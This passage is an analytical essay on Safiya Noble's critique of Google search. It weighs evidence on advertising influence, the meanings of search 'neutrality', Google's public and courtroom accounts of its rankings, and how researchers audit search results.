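Noble's best-known support comes from Google's founders. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a company selling phone advertisements would find hard to justify to its advertisers. They cited a report that one search engine, OpenText, had sold places at the top of its results.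 They had also noticed that a search for an airline's name on a major engine did not return the airline's home page, after the airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that search. They worried more about subtler favours, such as a search company slightly raising the scores of friendly companies, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

The appendix is good evidence that the temptation existed and that Brin and Page understood it. But they were describing other companies, two years before Google launched AdWords, and they offered their warning as a reason to have a transparent search engine run by academics. The appendix can't show that Google later did what they feared.

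Google says that advertisers get no "ranking boosts". An older help page, quoted in Search Engine Land's *No, Buying Ads Still Won't Help You With Google's Free Listings*, said that advertising neither helped nor harmed a site's ranking. A company would probably say this whether or not it was true.

The trial was a tougher test, because the government's lawyers had access to internal documents and a strong motive to expose any sale of rankings. The court found that organic links are unpaid, and none of the ranking signals it describes uses advertisers' payments. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of both search and advertising, testified that AdWords had "no influence at all on the organic results, as I understood then". The qualification matters because he was not at Google when AdWords began. He added that such influence would be shocking anywhere in the industry (U.S. District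 Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023).

Raghavan also testified that about 80 percent of queries show no advertisements. That figure limits any general claim that advertisers shape search, but it doesn't rule out Noble's case, because her 2011 results page carried advertisements. All of them were pornographic or hypersexual, compared with half of the organic results. If the advertising system had determined both, they might have matched more closely. The comparison is only suggestive, and the overlap could arise without advertising affecting the rankings, because a pornography company that bids on a phrase is also likely to optimize its site for it. A better test would track a site's organic position before and after it bought advertisements, alongside similar sites that bought none.

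Noble also confuses two mechanisms when she writes that "PageRank prioritizes ads on a page". PageRank scores web pages by their links. An auction selects the advertisements based on the advertiser's bid, the advertisement's relevance and the quality of the site it links to. As a claim about direct influence, her account lacks support, and the available evidence suggests the opposite.

The evidence of commercial pressure on the people who ran search is much better. In February 2019 Google feared it would miss its quarterly revenue target, and its advertising executives declared an internal emergency. The announcement appears in an email chain, Fisher and Dischler (2019), *Search revenue code yellow*. Google normally kept a firewall between its search and advertising teams, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*. During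 the seven-week emergency, the company reassigned search and browser engineers to find out why queries had slowed. The Justice Department argued that more queries can mean more revenue, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

The search executives were uneasy about this. In emails collected in Gomes (2019), *Getting ridiculous*, Ben Gomes, the head of search, complained that "we are getting too close to the money". His colleague Nick Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The advertising team worked on the price, and finance wanted the search team to increase the quantity, meaning the number of searches. Shashi Thakur saw a conflict between this goal and good service, because someone who finds an answer quickly may search less. Improving the product could therefore reduce queries in the short term.

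The same emails are evidence against direct influence. Fox wrote that the search team's objective "isn't revenue (or even queries)", and Thakur wrote that the founders had a good reason for separating search from advertising. Because these were private messages between colleagues, they are more persuasive than a public denial. Commercial pressure could still affect the results page in other ways. Search Engine Journal quotes an email in which Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, said the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". A layout can change what people notice and click without changing the order of the organic results.

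All this happened about eight years after Noble saved her page, and none of it concerns pornography. The court describes a 2020 experiment closer to her problem, in which Google deliberately made its results worse by one point on an internal quality scale for about three months. Removing all of Wikipedia would have lowered the score by about half a point. Global search revenue fell by between 0.66 and 0.99 percent. Pandu Nayak, a Google executive, cautioned that larger declines in quality might drive away far more traffic. Raghavan testified that overloading a page with advertisements makes people leave, so Google also has a commercial reason to treat users well.

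But these are effects across billions of searches. If a large general decline cost less than one percent of revenue, demeaning results for one query would hardly have affected it. Google could have left pornography at the top of the results for "black girls" for years, without any advertiser asking for it, because doing so lost the company so little money. No published document shows that this happened, but it is a more plausible way for the profit motive to have affected the results Noble saw than an advertising system that secretly ranked the organic results.

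## In what sense could a search engine be neutral?

Links, clicks and a company's indifference to one small query could have put pornography at the top of the results for "black girls" without anybody at Google wanting it there. Someone defending Google might call such a system neutral, and Noble would deny it. They might agree about every fact, because people use "neutral" for at least five different claims about a search engine:

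- Nobody who builds or runs it intends to discriminate.
- It applies the same procedure to every query.
- It is only a tool, so any good or harm comes from how people use it.
- It faithfully reflects the web, or the people who search it.
- Its results treat different groups equally.

### Good intentions and uniform rules

A company can build a search engine without meaning to discriminate against anyone, and no published evidence suggests that Google set out to demean Black girls. Noble's screenshots couldn't reveal such an intention, and neither her argument nor Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias requires one. Intentions matter when people decide how much to blame a company, but a parent can't tell from them what a child will find. They also matter less once the company has heard the complaints, because leaving the results alone is then a decision.

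It is less clear whether search engines treat every query alike. They rely on general formulas, since nobody could order the results for millions of queries by hand, but they also make exceptions. *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, a 2006 essay by the law professor Eric Goldman, lists several. According to the version on InformIT, Ask.com reportedly blocked all results for some searches about the sexual abuse of children. Few people would want it to drop that exception for the sake of consistency. Noble cites a 2002 study by Benjamin Edelman and Jonathan Zittrain, who found that Google was leaving neo-Nazi sites out of its results to comply with local law, without telling searchers.

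A search engine could drop all such exceptions and still produce the page Noble saw. The same rule, promoting the pages earlier searchers chose, serves people looking for bread recipes well but gives Black girls whatever other people wanted when they searched for "black girls".

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson describes another way uniform rules produce unequal results. In *Algorithmic Bias*, a paper in *Synthese*, she argues that programs can pick up social patterns from data without any programmer directing them to. Software with no information about race may still rely on a proxy, an innocent-looking attribute that correlates with race, such as a postcode. Removing the proxy can make the software less accurate, because the attribute may also carry useful information. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

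Popularity could be a proxy of this kind in search. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) imagines that Black-run businesses tend to be less popular than white-run ones. If engineers give popularity more weight, Black-run businesses fall in the rankings, even though the formula doesn't include race. Proxies aren't needed to explain why the results for "black girls" concerned race, because the query names the group. But they may help explain why a page like the Illinois youth club's would rank low, since a lack of links and visitors could reflect a lack of money.

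### Tools and the people who use them

Philosophers were arguing about whether tools can be neutral long before Google existed. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that people should judge machines by more than their efficiency and side effects, because machines can also "embody specific forms of power and authority". His most famous example is the bridges over Long Island's parkways. In his account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black people who depended on buses away from the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this in 1999, pointing out that the parkways excluded buses anyway and that other roads led to the beach.

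Winner's example of the tomato harvester is closer to Noble's case. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes cheaply, but only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Winner thought years of research had favoured the people who already had land and money, though he did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers.

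He distinguished such cases from technologies that may require a particular political arrangement, as the atomic bomb seems to require a strict chain of command. Noble comes close to this stronger claim when she calls algorithmic oppression fundamental to how the web operates, but her evidence fits the weaker claim better. Google's results for "black girls" improved within about a year while Google remained a commercial search engine, so commercial search did not require the pornographic results.

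Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of tools in a 2014 chapter named after the slogan "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". For Pitt, a value is something that people hold and that moves them to act, so a bridge can't have values. He argues that the plans for one of Robert Moses's bridges contain measurements but no values. Pitt also sees no good way to decide whose values a large project would contain, because many people with different aims contribute to it.

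In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Boaz Miller argued that technology can literally embody values, because an object's material properties help to regulate what people can do. Objects also last, so their effects continue after their designers have gone. A bridge that is too low for buses still blocks them even if the current highway department wants to let them through.

Miller's argument is convincing for bridges, but Noble's criticism doesn't depend on it. If Pitt is correct and Google's software contains no values, the values belong to the people who decided what to count, how to weight it and when to step in, and Noble can criticize them instead. Pitt's view doesn't move the blame to the searcher either, because Noble was making an innocent use of Google, looking for something to interest a group of children.

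In Pitt's sense, every search engine is neutral, even one built to return only racist pages, so the word can't distinguish a good search engine from a bad one. The comparison with a gun or a knife also fails because a manufacturer gives up control of a knife by selling it, while Google still runs its search engine and can change the results for every user at once.

### The mirror defence

On 21 October 2013 the United Nations launched its campaign, created by the agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai, based on Google's autosuggestions. The posters showed women of colour with the suggestions over their mouths. Google completed "women should not" with "have rights" and "vote", and "women need to" with "be put in their places" and "be controlled". The art director, Christopher Hunt, said the searches had shocked his team. A copywriter, Kareem Shuhaibar, said the posters showed how far away gender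 equality still was.

Hunt and Shuhaibar treated the suggestions as evidence about the public. Noble thought the campaign was an important critique of sexist attitudes, but it troubled her that it presented search as a mirror of users' beliefs. That view leads to the mirror defence, the argument that biased output only reflects the web or its users, so the system is not at fault. On this argument, nobody need ask why the search engine displayed these phrases.

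There are good arguments for this view. Google did not make up the suggestions. Hiding them wouldn't make anybody less sexist, and might conceal a problem that the public ought to know about. The UN campaign would have been impossible if Google had removed every sexist completion. Anyone who corrects the reflection must also decide what people should see instead, and a private company may be a poor choice to decide that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Algorithms We Trust* makes this argument about rankings. It describes PageRank as meant to reflect "the organic structure of the Internet", and warns that once humans help to shape the results, somebody has to watch them.

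Autosuggestions are the best case for calling a search engine neutral, because they come most directly from what people type. The completions for "women cannot" included "drive" and "be bishops". Saudi Arabia did not let women drive until 2018, and the Church of England had voted down a proposal for women bishops in November 2012. Some people who typed those words may have been following the news or looking for arguments against the bans. The completions show that people typed the phrases, but not how many did or whether they agreed with them. That is a problem for the campaign, and for anyone who uses the suggestions to measure sexism. But later users saw only the phrase, whatever earlier searchers had meant by it.

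It isn't even clear what organic results should mirror. Some share of the pages that mention Black girls is pornographic, and those pages attract some share of the links and some share of the clicks. The three shares could differ widely, and a list of ten results can't match them all. The law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) that a search engine that added no values of its own would also be a bad one. The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please* quotes his conclusion that such an engine "would merely replicate the underlying biases of the web itself", including its commercialism and spam.

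The mirror defence holds that search results merely give people what they ask for. One of Noble's two replies is that people got pornography without typing "porn". But the search engine may have ranked those pages highly because users clicked on them, so this reply doesn't prove that anything besides popularity shaped the results.

Some people who search Google for "black girls" want pornography and others don't, so whichever results come first, one group will have to type something more. Putting pornography first is open to objection because the extra work falls on people such as a stepmother, a student or a black girl herself, who may not know what to add. If pornography came last, the people who wanted it would know exactly which word to add. Google could have chosen either default with the same click records.

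Noble also replies that a minority is always outnumbered in a vote about itself. Suppose Black women and girls make 1,000 of every 10,000 searches for "black girls", that every search ends in one click, and that 60 percent of the other 9,000 clicks go to pornography. Even if none of the 1,000 do, pornography still gets 5,400 clicks, or 54 percent of the total. Black women and girls would have to make more than one in six of the searches to bring that share below half. These figures are invented, but whenever every click counts equally, a group that makes a tenth of the searches can't move the total by more than a tenth. Diaz (2005), in *Through the Google Goggles*, an honours thesis Noble draws on, had already reported the complaint that ranking by popularity silences minority opinion.

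Search results aren't necessarily unfair to a group just because its members are outnumbered by the other people searching for it. Dentists are probably a small minority of the people who search for "dentists", but this does them no harm, because most of the others are looking for a dentist. Ranking by popularity harms Black girls because many of the other searchers want something that demeans them. Noble therefore needs her history of the Jezebel stereotype here too, to explain why this majority is different from the people looking for a dentist.

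The two replies are slightly at odds. When Noble asks why nobody had to type "porn", she is denying that popularity explains the results, but her point about minorities assumes for the sake of argument that it does. She allows for both when she writes that, even if popularity did decide the order, "what is most popular is not necessarily what is most true". Given the evidence about clicks from the antitrust trial, she would be safer granting that the results may have reflected what most searchers wanted, and arguing that this was no reason to show them to everyone.

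### Equal results for different groups

Noble's cases count most strongly against the claim that Google's results treated groups equally. The clearest example is Kabir Ali's pair of image searches, one for Black teenagers and one for white teenagers. The results for "black girls" are weaker evidence of inequality, because Google also sexualized or commercialized girls of other groups.

That finding shows why equal treatment can't be the whole standard. If Google had returned five sexualized results for every group of girls, it would have treated them equally but demeaned them all. Noble's complaint is partly about how Black girls fare compared with others and partly about how a search engine should present any group. The second part would stand even if every group fared equally badly.

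Someone also has to decide what should be equal. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses at random. If it draws one name from the six, a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If it first draws a party and then a candidate, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has one chance in four and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can't give equal chances to both the parties and the candidates.

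Noble's search for "professor style" raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one professor in fifty is a Black woman. A page of fifty photographs could match the profession by including one Black woman, or it could show every group equally often. No search engine can do both while the profession is unequal. A search engine can meet a standard of equality for a given query, but only after someone has chosen the standard.

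### The case against "search neutrality"

The demand for neutral search first became prominent through a commercial dispute. Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and the site fell from the top three results to a rank in the seventies, although Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it highly. The Raffs began campaigning for "search neutrality", the principle that search engines should rank pages by relevance alone. The law professor Frank Pasquale made a related case to Congress, arguing that search companies should accept the kind of rules they wanted for telephone and cable companies, namely common-carrier rules, which require even-handed service.

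Goldman had already rejected the ideal of neutrality. He regards search engines as media companies, whose staff decide which factors affect the ranking and by how much. Automation moves these editorial judgements into the system's design but doesn't remove them. Goldman considers the resulting bias beneficial because it is how a search engine gives users what they want. He thought its most problematic aspect was the "winner-take-all" effect of the top places, which he expected personalized search to remove.

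By 2011, personalization had not kept pornography out of Noble's results for "black girls". Better personalization would have done so, but it would not have resolved her whole complaint. People who wanted pornography would still have received it when they searched for "black girls", and would have formed the same impression of black girls.

Grimmelmann found eight different meanings of search neutrality in the literature and thought none could support sensible regulation. *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), his blog post announcing the chapter, discusses several. It argues that treating all websites equally makes no sense, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. A duty to maximize users' satisfaction is too vague to enforce, and a duty to return only "good" results would let regulators dictate what people may see. About Foundem, he asked, "Who is to say that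 Yahoo! was right and Google was wrong?"

He also warned that if the law required Google to use one fully public formula and forbade it to demote individual sites, spammers could exploit the formula and Google would struggle to stop them. In searches for "black girls", such a neutrality rule might have protected the pornographic sites that Noble wanted Google to move.

Goldman and Grimmelmann rely mainly on the practical point that someone has to make the choices. Phillips-Brown argues that strict neutrality is impossible in principle. By his definition, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if no other value affects its ranking. But relevance has several dimensions, including how much a page tells the reader and how popular its subject is. For the query "hurricane", one page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and then discuss an obscure storm, while another might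 explain the process briefly and then discuss Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative and the second covers a more popular subject, and the idea of relevance doesn't determine how to weigh informativeness against popularity.

Sometimes the searcher's purpose determines how to weigh the dimensions, but the purpose of a child who is just curious about hurricanes isn't precise enough for that. The designers then have to rely on some other value, such as low cost or educational benefit. Phillips-Brown's argument depends on the claim that no single weighting is correct, which some philosophers dispute.

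Johnson comes to a similar conclusion about machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, where her main example is software that predicts reoffending. The data never fully determine what a program should infer, and its mistakes have consequences, so designers must judge which mistakes matter most. Feminist philosophers of science had made the same argument about scientists.

Goldman and Grimmelmann share few of Noble's political aims, but they agree with her that people at Google make the judgements behind a ranking, so neither could consistently accept the excuse that the algorithm is responsible. Some biases are also avoidable, even though perfect neutrality is impossible. Phillips-Brown gives the results Noble reported as an example, since search engines could simply not return them. He writes that in mid-2024 the major search engines no longer gave sexualized results for "black girls"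 but still gave them for "Argentinian girls" and "Thai girls".

The same argument makes it harder for Noble to say what Google should do. If every ranking involves judgement, she can't ask the company to become neutral and has to say which judgements would be better. Goldman (2011), in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, quotes Grimmelmann's warning to critics who want Google to steer users towards views that differ from the users' own. Their goal, Grimmelmann writes, is "not properly described as search neutrality", because they are claiming to know which results are correct.

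Phillips-Brown illustrates the problem with Holocaust denial. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page claiming that it didn't. The page was relevant to the question, so an engine that aimed only at relevance would have been right to rank it highly. Google later stopped showing the page because it was false, which means Google was also aiming at truth. By the same reasoning, an engine that aims only at relevance becomes biased, in Phillips-Brown's technical sense, if its designers move relevant pages down to protect a group's dignity, so Noble has to argue that relevance is too narrow an aim.

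Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* proposes a different aim, which is to help users reach their own goals. It regards a search engine as an adviser rather than a passive conduit or an editor. By that standard, the results Noble got in 2011 were bad advice for what she was looking for, though the same page would have been good advice for someone who wanted pornography. Because the standard is based on the user's goals, it doesn't address her concern for girls who never see the page.

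In *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) offer four models of a good search engine: a customer servant, a librarian, a journalist and a teacher. A customer servant might put pornography first if most customers wanted it, whereas a librarian would probably ask what the searcher had in mind or offer a range of material. Noble would prefer something closer to the librarian. But she also records that library catalogues have used insulting subject headings for women, Black people and Jewish people, so librarians' judgements need scrutiny too.

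A better rule isn't hard to write for the query that started her research. When a search names a group of people and contains no sexual term, the engine could leave out pornography. The rule would treat all groups alike, and people who want pornography would only have to add a word. It wouldn't change the results for "professor style", or remove articles on why black women are angry from a search for "black women". People disagree about what a good results page for those queries would contain, and Noble's examples don't resolve that disagreement.

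### Which senses matter to Noble's argument

Noble can grant that nobody at Google meant to discriminate and that the software followed the same procedure for every query. Her cases don't refute either claim, and the results page would have been just as demeaning if both were true. She also doesn't need to settle the dispute between Pitt and Miller over whether an object can contain values, because Google's staff made the decisions either way.

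Noble has to refute the mirror defence, which holds that Google's results only reflected what searchers wanted. Screenshots can't show that the results misrepresented what searchers wanted, and the results may well have represented it accurately. The defence fails because, even if most searchers wanted those results, it doesn't follow that Google was not at fault. Google could have shown a different page given the same facts about searchers.

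The claim of equal treatment is false for some queries, most clearly for the two searches about teenagers. Noble's charge of racism depends on that inequality, because it wouldn't apply to an engine that degraded every group alike. Her objection to showing pornography to a child who types "black girls" would hold even if the engine treated other groups just as badly.

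## How does belief in neutrality keep bias out of sight?

Noble thinks the mirror defence persuades the public, even if it fails as an argument, and that this helps explain why so few people objected to the results for "black girls". In her account, people trust the ranking, so they don't look for bias in it. When a result is plainly offensive, the company blames the software, the web or the searcher's choice of words, and outsiders can't inspect the software to check. They treat each case as an isolated error and expect anyone who suspects more to prove that somebody at the company meant it.

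### Trust in the ranking

Noble takes her figures from two Pew surveys of American internet users. In February 2012, 66 percent of people who used search engines called them a fair and unbiased source of information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012*. About 28 percent thought all or almost all of the information they found was accurate or trustworthy, and another 45 percent thought most of it was.

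Noble also reports that 62 percent didn't know the difference between paid and unpaid results. She lists this with the 2012 findings, but it comes from a telephone survey of May and June 2004, which Fallows (2005) described in *Search Engine Users*. In that survey, 18 percent of searchers said they could always tell which results were paid for, but Noble gives the figure as 8 percent. By her figures, trust also rose slightly, from 64 percent to 66, but the 64 percent covered only people who searched at least once a day. The share among all searchers was 68 percent, so trust had not risen.

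These corrections don't weaken Noble's main point. When she saved her results pages, about two-thirds of searchers thought search engines were fair. The figures are too old to describe people who now read AI Overviews.

Much of that trust was probably reasonable. Someone who looks up a shop's opening hours soon finds out whether the hours were right, but may carry the confidence gained that way over to searches about a group of people they have never met, where they have no such check. The surveys can't confirm this because their questions were about search engines in general. They also showed that trust and disappointment can go together. In 2012, about four in ten searchers had met contradictory results and couldn't work out which were correct.

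### The search for "Jew"

The best record of how a company explains a bad search result comes from 2004, seven years before Noble's screenshot. That March, Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004) reported that Google's top result for "Jew", out of more than 1.72 million pages, was an antisemitic hate site. Snopes found that the site had ranked first on and off since 2001 and that hardly anyone had noticed.

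David Krane, Google's director of corporate communications, was surprised to hear of it. He told the Jewish Journal that Google "merely reflects what is on the Web" and made no changes by hand unless a page broke the law, though he promised to alert the engineers. A Google representative quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) went further, saying the company was "not able to make any manual changes to the results."

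Some people who might have been expected to object accepted this, including Jonathan Bernstein, a regional director of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. He said that nobody could really ask Google not to list the site. He thought parents had to prepare their children for such things, and that seeing more antisemitism at least made it easier to respond to. But according to JTA, Senator Charles Schumer called on Google to retool its results, and the ADL urged it to put a warning on the site and others like it.

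Google responded with a notice headed "An explanation of our search results". In it, Google pointed out that searches for "Judaism", "Jewish" and "Jewish people" gave informative results. It said the results for "Jew" on its own were different because antisemites often used the word, while Jewish organisations tended to write "Jewish". It added that people looking for information about Jewish people would be more likely to type one of the other terms. Sergey Brin also wrote personally to the ADL, which said it was "extremely pleased that Google has heard our concerns".

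Noble objects that Google was making searchers responsible for its results, and that blaming the computer was apparently good enough for the ADL. This is a little hard on the ADL. It had asked for a warning and got one, and its press release described the notice as a stopgap until Google made technical changes. What happened afterwards supports Noble better. When she searched again in 2012, the results were still a mixture of antisemitic and informative sites, with a beige box at the foot of the page linking to the explanation. (She dates Google's statement to 2011, but the company had posted it by the spring of 2004.)

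The notice is an awkward example of concealment because it drew attention to the problem and gave a plausible cause. Google never published anything as informative about searches for "black girls". But the notice explained why the software had gone wrong without discussing whether Google should do anything about it.

J. Weekly reported that the hate site dropped out of the results for "Jew" within weeks, although Google said it wouldn't remove the site. This may have happened because bloggers had been linking the word to Wikipedia's article to push that article up.

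### What Google had already removed

Edelman and Zittrain's study of the neo-Nazi sites that Google left out, *Localized Google search result exclusions*, dates from October 2002, about eighteen months before Google's representative said that staff couldn't change results by hand. The two Harvard researchers took a list of several thousand sites that were controversial or likely to be, most of them connected with white supremacy, and checked how many pages Google reported for each on google.com and on its French and German sites. They found 113 sites wholly or partly missing from the French version, and 65 of those were missing from the German version too. All three versions used the same index of about 2.5 billion pages, so Google had to be screening the sites out afterwards.

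One of the excluded sites was the one that later ranked first in searches for "Jew", according to *Study Tallies Sites Blocked by Google* (2002). Google told InternetNews that it removed sites that might conflict with local laws, case by case, after receiving complaints.

So the claim that Google could not change its results was false. Krane's version, which made an exception for illegal pages, was accurate. Google could have removed the site from google.com but chose not to, because American law did not require removal.

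That decision may have been right. Danny Sullivan, who edited the trade site Search Engine Watch, told CBS News that dropping a website from a search engine was to some degree censorship. Removal was also a crude tool. Edelman found that Google was still blocking one Scandinavian site after its content had changed from white supremacy to legal questions in Chinese. Removing the top result also only moves up the next one, which might be no better. Google could have defended its decision on these grounds, but it said instead that it couldn't act, which left its critics no reasons to dispute.

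Google told users when it removed pages after copyright complaints, but it did not tell French and German users that it had removed the hate sites. "People don't know what they don't know," Zittrain said. He and Edelman knew of no way to get the full list of removed sites from outside Google, and they asked the company for it.

They got as far as they did with an algorithm audit, which tests a system from outside by sending it chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. This worked because an unfiltered version of Google existed alongside the filtered ones. Noble had no second version to compare with hers, such as one without the advertising business or one that weighted clicks differently.

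### One error at a time

Google had a fair case in 2004 that "Jew" was an anomaly, since the neighbouring searches gave good results. The argument became harder to accept as similar cases followed in other parts of the results page:

- In November 2009 an image search for Michelle Obama returned a picture of her as a monkey. The Independent's *Google explains racist, anti-Semitic search results* (2009) reported that Google apologised for any upset but would not remove pages merely because people complained about them.
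- In June 2012 Google settled a claim by a French antiracist organisation over autosuggestions that attached the word "Jew" to people's names.
- In December 2016 Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" within hours of hearing about it, according to The Forward.
- On 12 December 2016 a spokesperson indicated to Fortune (2016) that the company didn't intend to change the results that led people to Holocaust denial. Eight days later, as Fortune (2016) also reported, Google announced improvements to its algorithm.
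- In May 2017 the row of pictures above the results for "Holocaust historians" included Holocaust deniers.
- In December 2022 Google displayed an antisemitic trope as its definition of "Jew". It explained that it licensed definitions from dictionary publishers, and blocked this one, as The Algemeiner's *‘Our Apologies’* (2022) reported.

Google may well have been right about the immediate cause each time. The 2022 definition, for example, did come from someone else's dictionary. Half a dozen incidents in eighteen years, among billions of searches, can't show how common such results were, for the same reason that Noble's searches can't.

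These cases do show the drawback of handling each one separately. The newspaper article that prompted Google to remove the suggestion "are Jews evil" also named "are Muslims bad", which Google left in place for at least the first few days. When a company fixes only what people complain about, the outcome depends on who complains. The ADL, a national organisation, received a letter from Google's co-founder, while Noble's stepdaughter and her cousins had nobody comparable to write on their behalf.

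The ADL itself grew less patient. In 2004, Bernstein thought nobody could ask Google not to list the hate site. By 2017, his colleague Jonathan Vick was describing "an algorithm that clearly needs human intervention" (quoted in Frommer, 2017, *ADL Calls on Google to Take Action*).

### Colour-blindness and the New Jim Code

Noble thinks the belief in neutral technology works much like colour-blindness, the idea in American racial politics that treating people fairly means ignoring their race. She draws on George Lipsitz, a scholar of Black studies, who argues that people who count only deliberate personal hostility as racism will overlook most of it. Institutions can steer money and opportunity towards one racial group for generations, but they rarely announce an intention to discriminate, so nothing they do looks racist to people who use that definition.

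Noble finds the same outlook in early writing about the internet. In his declaration of the independence of cyberspace, John Perry Barlow promised a world that everyone could enter without prejudice based on race or wealth. The user he imagined had no race or sex. Noble argues that this supposedly universal person has in practice been white, and that people who fit this default are the least likely to notice it.

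Search fits this pattern quite well. The PageRank formula doesn't refer to race, and an engineer can truthfully say so. If racism has to begin with somebody's hostility, then a page that demeans Black girls appears to have no racism behind it.

Colour-blindness can be a belief that race no longer makes much difference, or a rule that nobody should use race in making decisions. Noble's criticism is strong against the belief. The rule is harder to dismiss, and it does not always protect the powerful. French law forbade storing racial identity markers in databases, and an antiracist organisation used this strictly colour-blind law to bring a claim against Google, which ended in a settlement in 2012.

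The evidence is thinnest for the claim that complainants have to prove intent. Nothing in the record of the "Jew" case suggests that anybody demanded such proof from the ADL. But Google answered its critics as though they had accused it of antisemitism. It repeatedly denied endorsing the offensive sites in its notices and statements, and in 2016 it said it was sad that hate organisations still existed. Google could deny any sympathy with the sites without addressing the complaint, which was about their ranking.

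The Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin developed a related idea in *Race After Technology* (2019). Her phrase "the New Jim Code" alludes to Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and to *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment. Benjamin uses it for technologies that reproduce racial inequality but that people promote and accept as more objective than the openly discriminatory practices of the past.

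The idea of progress matters more to Benjamin's argument than to Noble's. A court that worries about prejudiced judges might adopt the kind of risk-scoring software that Angwin investigated. Anyone who then criticises the software can seem to want the prejudiced judges back. Benjamin's argument explains why such a system might escape scrutiny, but it can't show that a particular system is biased. Some programs may be fairer than the people they replaced, and the only way to find out is to compare their decisions.

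### Opinion in court, algorithm in public

Google has described its rankings differently to American judges. SearchKing, a company that placed advertisements on other people's websites, used PageRank to set its prices. In 2002 it sued Google for deliberately lowering its score. Google admitted lowering it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but argued that a PageRank was "simply Google's view or opinion" of a site's importance, and so protected as free speech.

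A federal court in Oklahoma agreed and dismissed the case in May 2003. Pinsent Masons reported that the court held the rankings were "fundamentally subjective in nature". Reason's *Google News* (2003) quotes the judge as seeing "no conceivable way to prove" that the relative significance Google gave to a website was false.

SearchKing's lawyer thought Google was being inconsistent in calling PageRank an opinion. In a comment quoted in Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing*, the lawyer pointed out that Google had a patent on PageRank and that its inventors had presented it as objective, and asked, "how does one 'invent' an opinion?" The calculation is objective, because anyone who puts the same links and damping factor into the formula gets the same score. But whether that score is a good measure of a page's importance is a matter of judgement. Similarly, a university can calculate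 a student's average mark exactly without settling who its best student is.

Courts extended this reasoning to results that a company had deliberately censored. A group of New Yorkers who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for $16 million, alleging that it blocked their work from its results in the United States. Judge Furman dismissed the suit in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (2014), comparing a search engine's choices to those of a newspaper editor who decides which stories to run and where to put them. He held that it made no difference that software produced the results, because engineers had written the software and built into it their judgements about what users would want. He took this point from *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012), a paper that Google had commissioned.

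Furman also acknowledged the view that search engines resemble cable television companies, which the Supreme Court has given weaker protection, partly because they mainly pass on other people's programmes. He didn't settle the question for every search engine. The plaintiffs had alleged that Baidu deliberately suppressed certain political views, which was plainly an editorial choice.

A company can publicly dismiss a complaint about a search result by pointing out that nobody intended it. But if the person complaining shows in an American court that somebody did intend it, then on Furman's reasoning this helps the company argue that the result is protected speech.

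Google told the Oklahoma court that its ranking was an opinion, and whether it contradicted itself depends on which of its public statements one compares with that claim. In *How we keep Search relevant and useful*, Google says that it ranks results algorithmically and does not use human curation to arrange them. This is compatible with calling the ranking an opinion, because a teacher who writes a marking scheme still decides what earns a mark, even if an assistant does the marking. Google's human raters also influence the criteria. From 2017, Search Engine Land reported, they could flag a result as upsetting or offensive. A flag did not change that page's ranking, but Google used the flags to teach its systems what to look for.

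Google could also say in 2016, without contradicting itself, that its results didn't reflect its own opinions or beliefs, if it meant opinions about Jews or the Holocaust, because it can call a page relevant without agreeing with it.

The 2009 notice is harder to defend. Google said in it that the beliefs and preferences of its employees "do not determine or impact our search results". That may have been true of their politics, but an engineer's view of what makes a page useful is also a belief, and Google had told the Oklahoma court that its rankings were made up of such views. The 2004 statement that staff were unable to make manual changes contradicts the record. By then Google had been removing sites in France and Germany for at least eighteen months, and had admitted in court to lowering SearchKing's score.

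The description Google gave in court suits Noble's argument better, because in it Google concedes that people at the company decide what deserves to come first. Free-speech law protects a newspaper editor from the government, but readers can still condemn the front page. Neither ruling excused a company for misdescribing its methods, and Furman expressly left open whether a search engine could be liable for false statements about how it produces its results.

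## What have later studies of search results and their readers found?

Noble's screenshots did not establish how often search engines returned demeaning results or whether those results changed what people believed. Answering these questions requires data from many searches and many readers. Researchers have tried to answer both since 2012, mostly using Google and more often studying gender than race. Google keeps changing its software, so each finding describes search at the time of the study.

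### How to audit a search engine

In an audit, a researcher varies one thing and keeps everything else the same. To test whether a search engine treats Black and white names differently, the researcher searches for both kinds of name on the same site, in the same weeks and by the same procedure, and compares the results. Kabir Ali compared a single pair of queries, but an audit uses hundreds of pairs, chosen by a rule set beforehand so that nobody can keep only the pairs with bad results.

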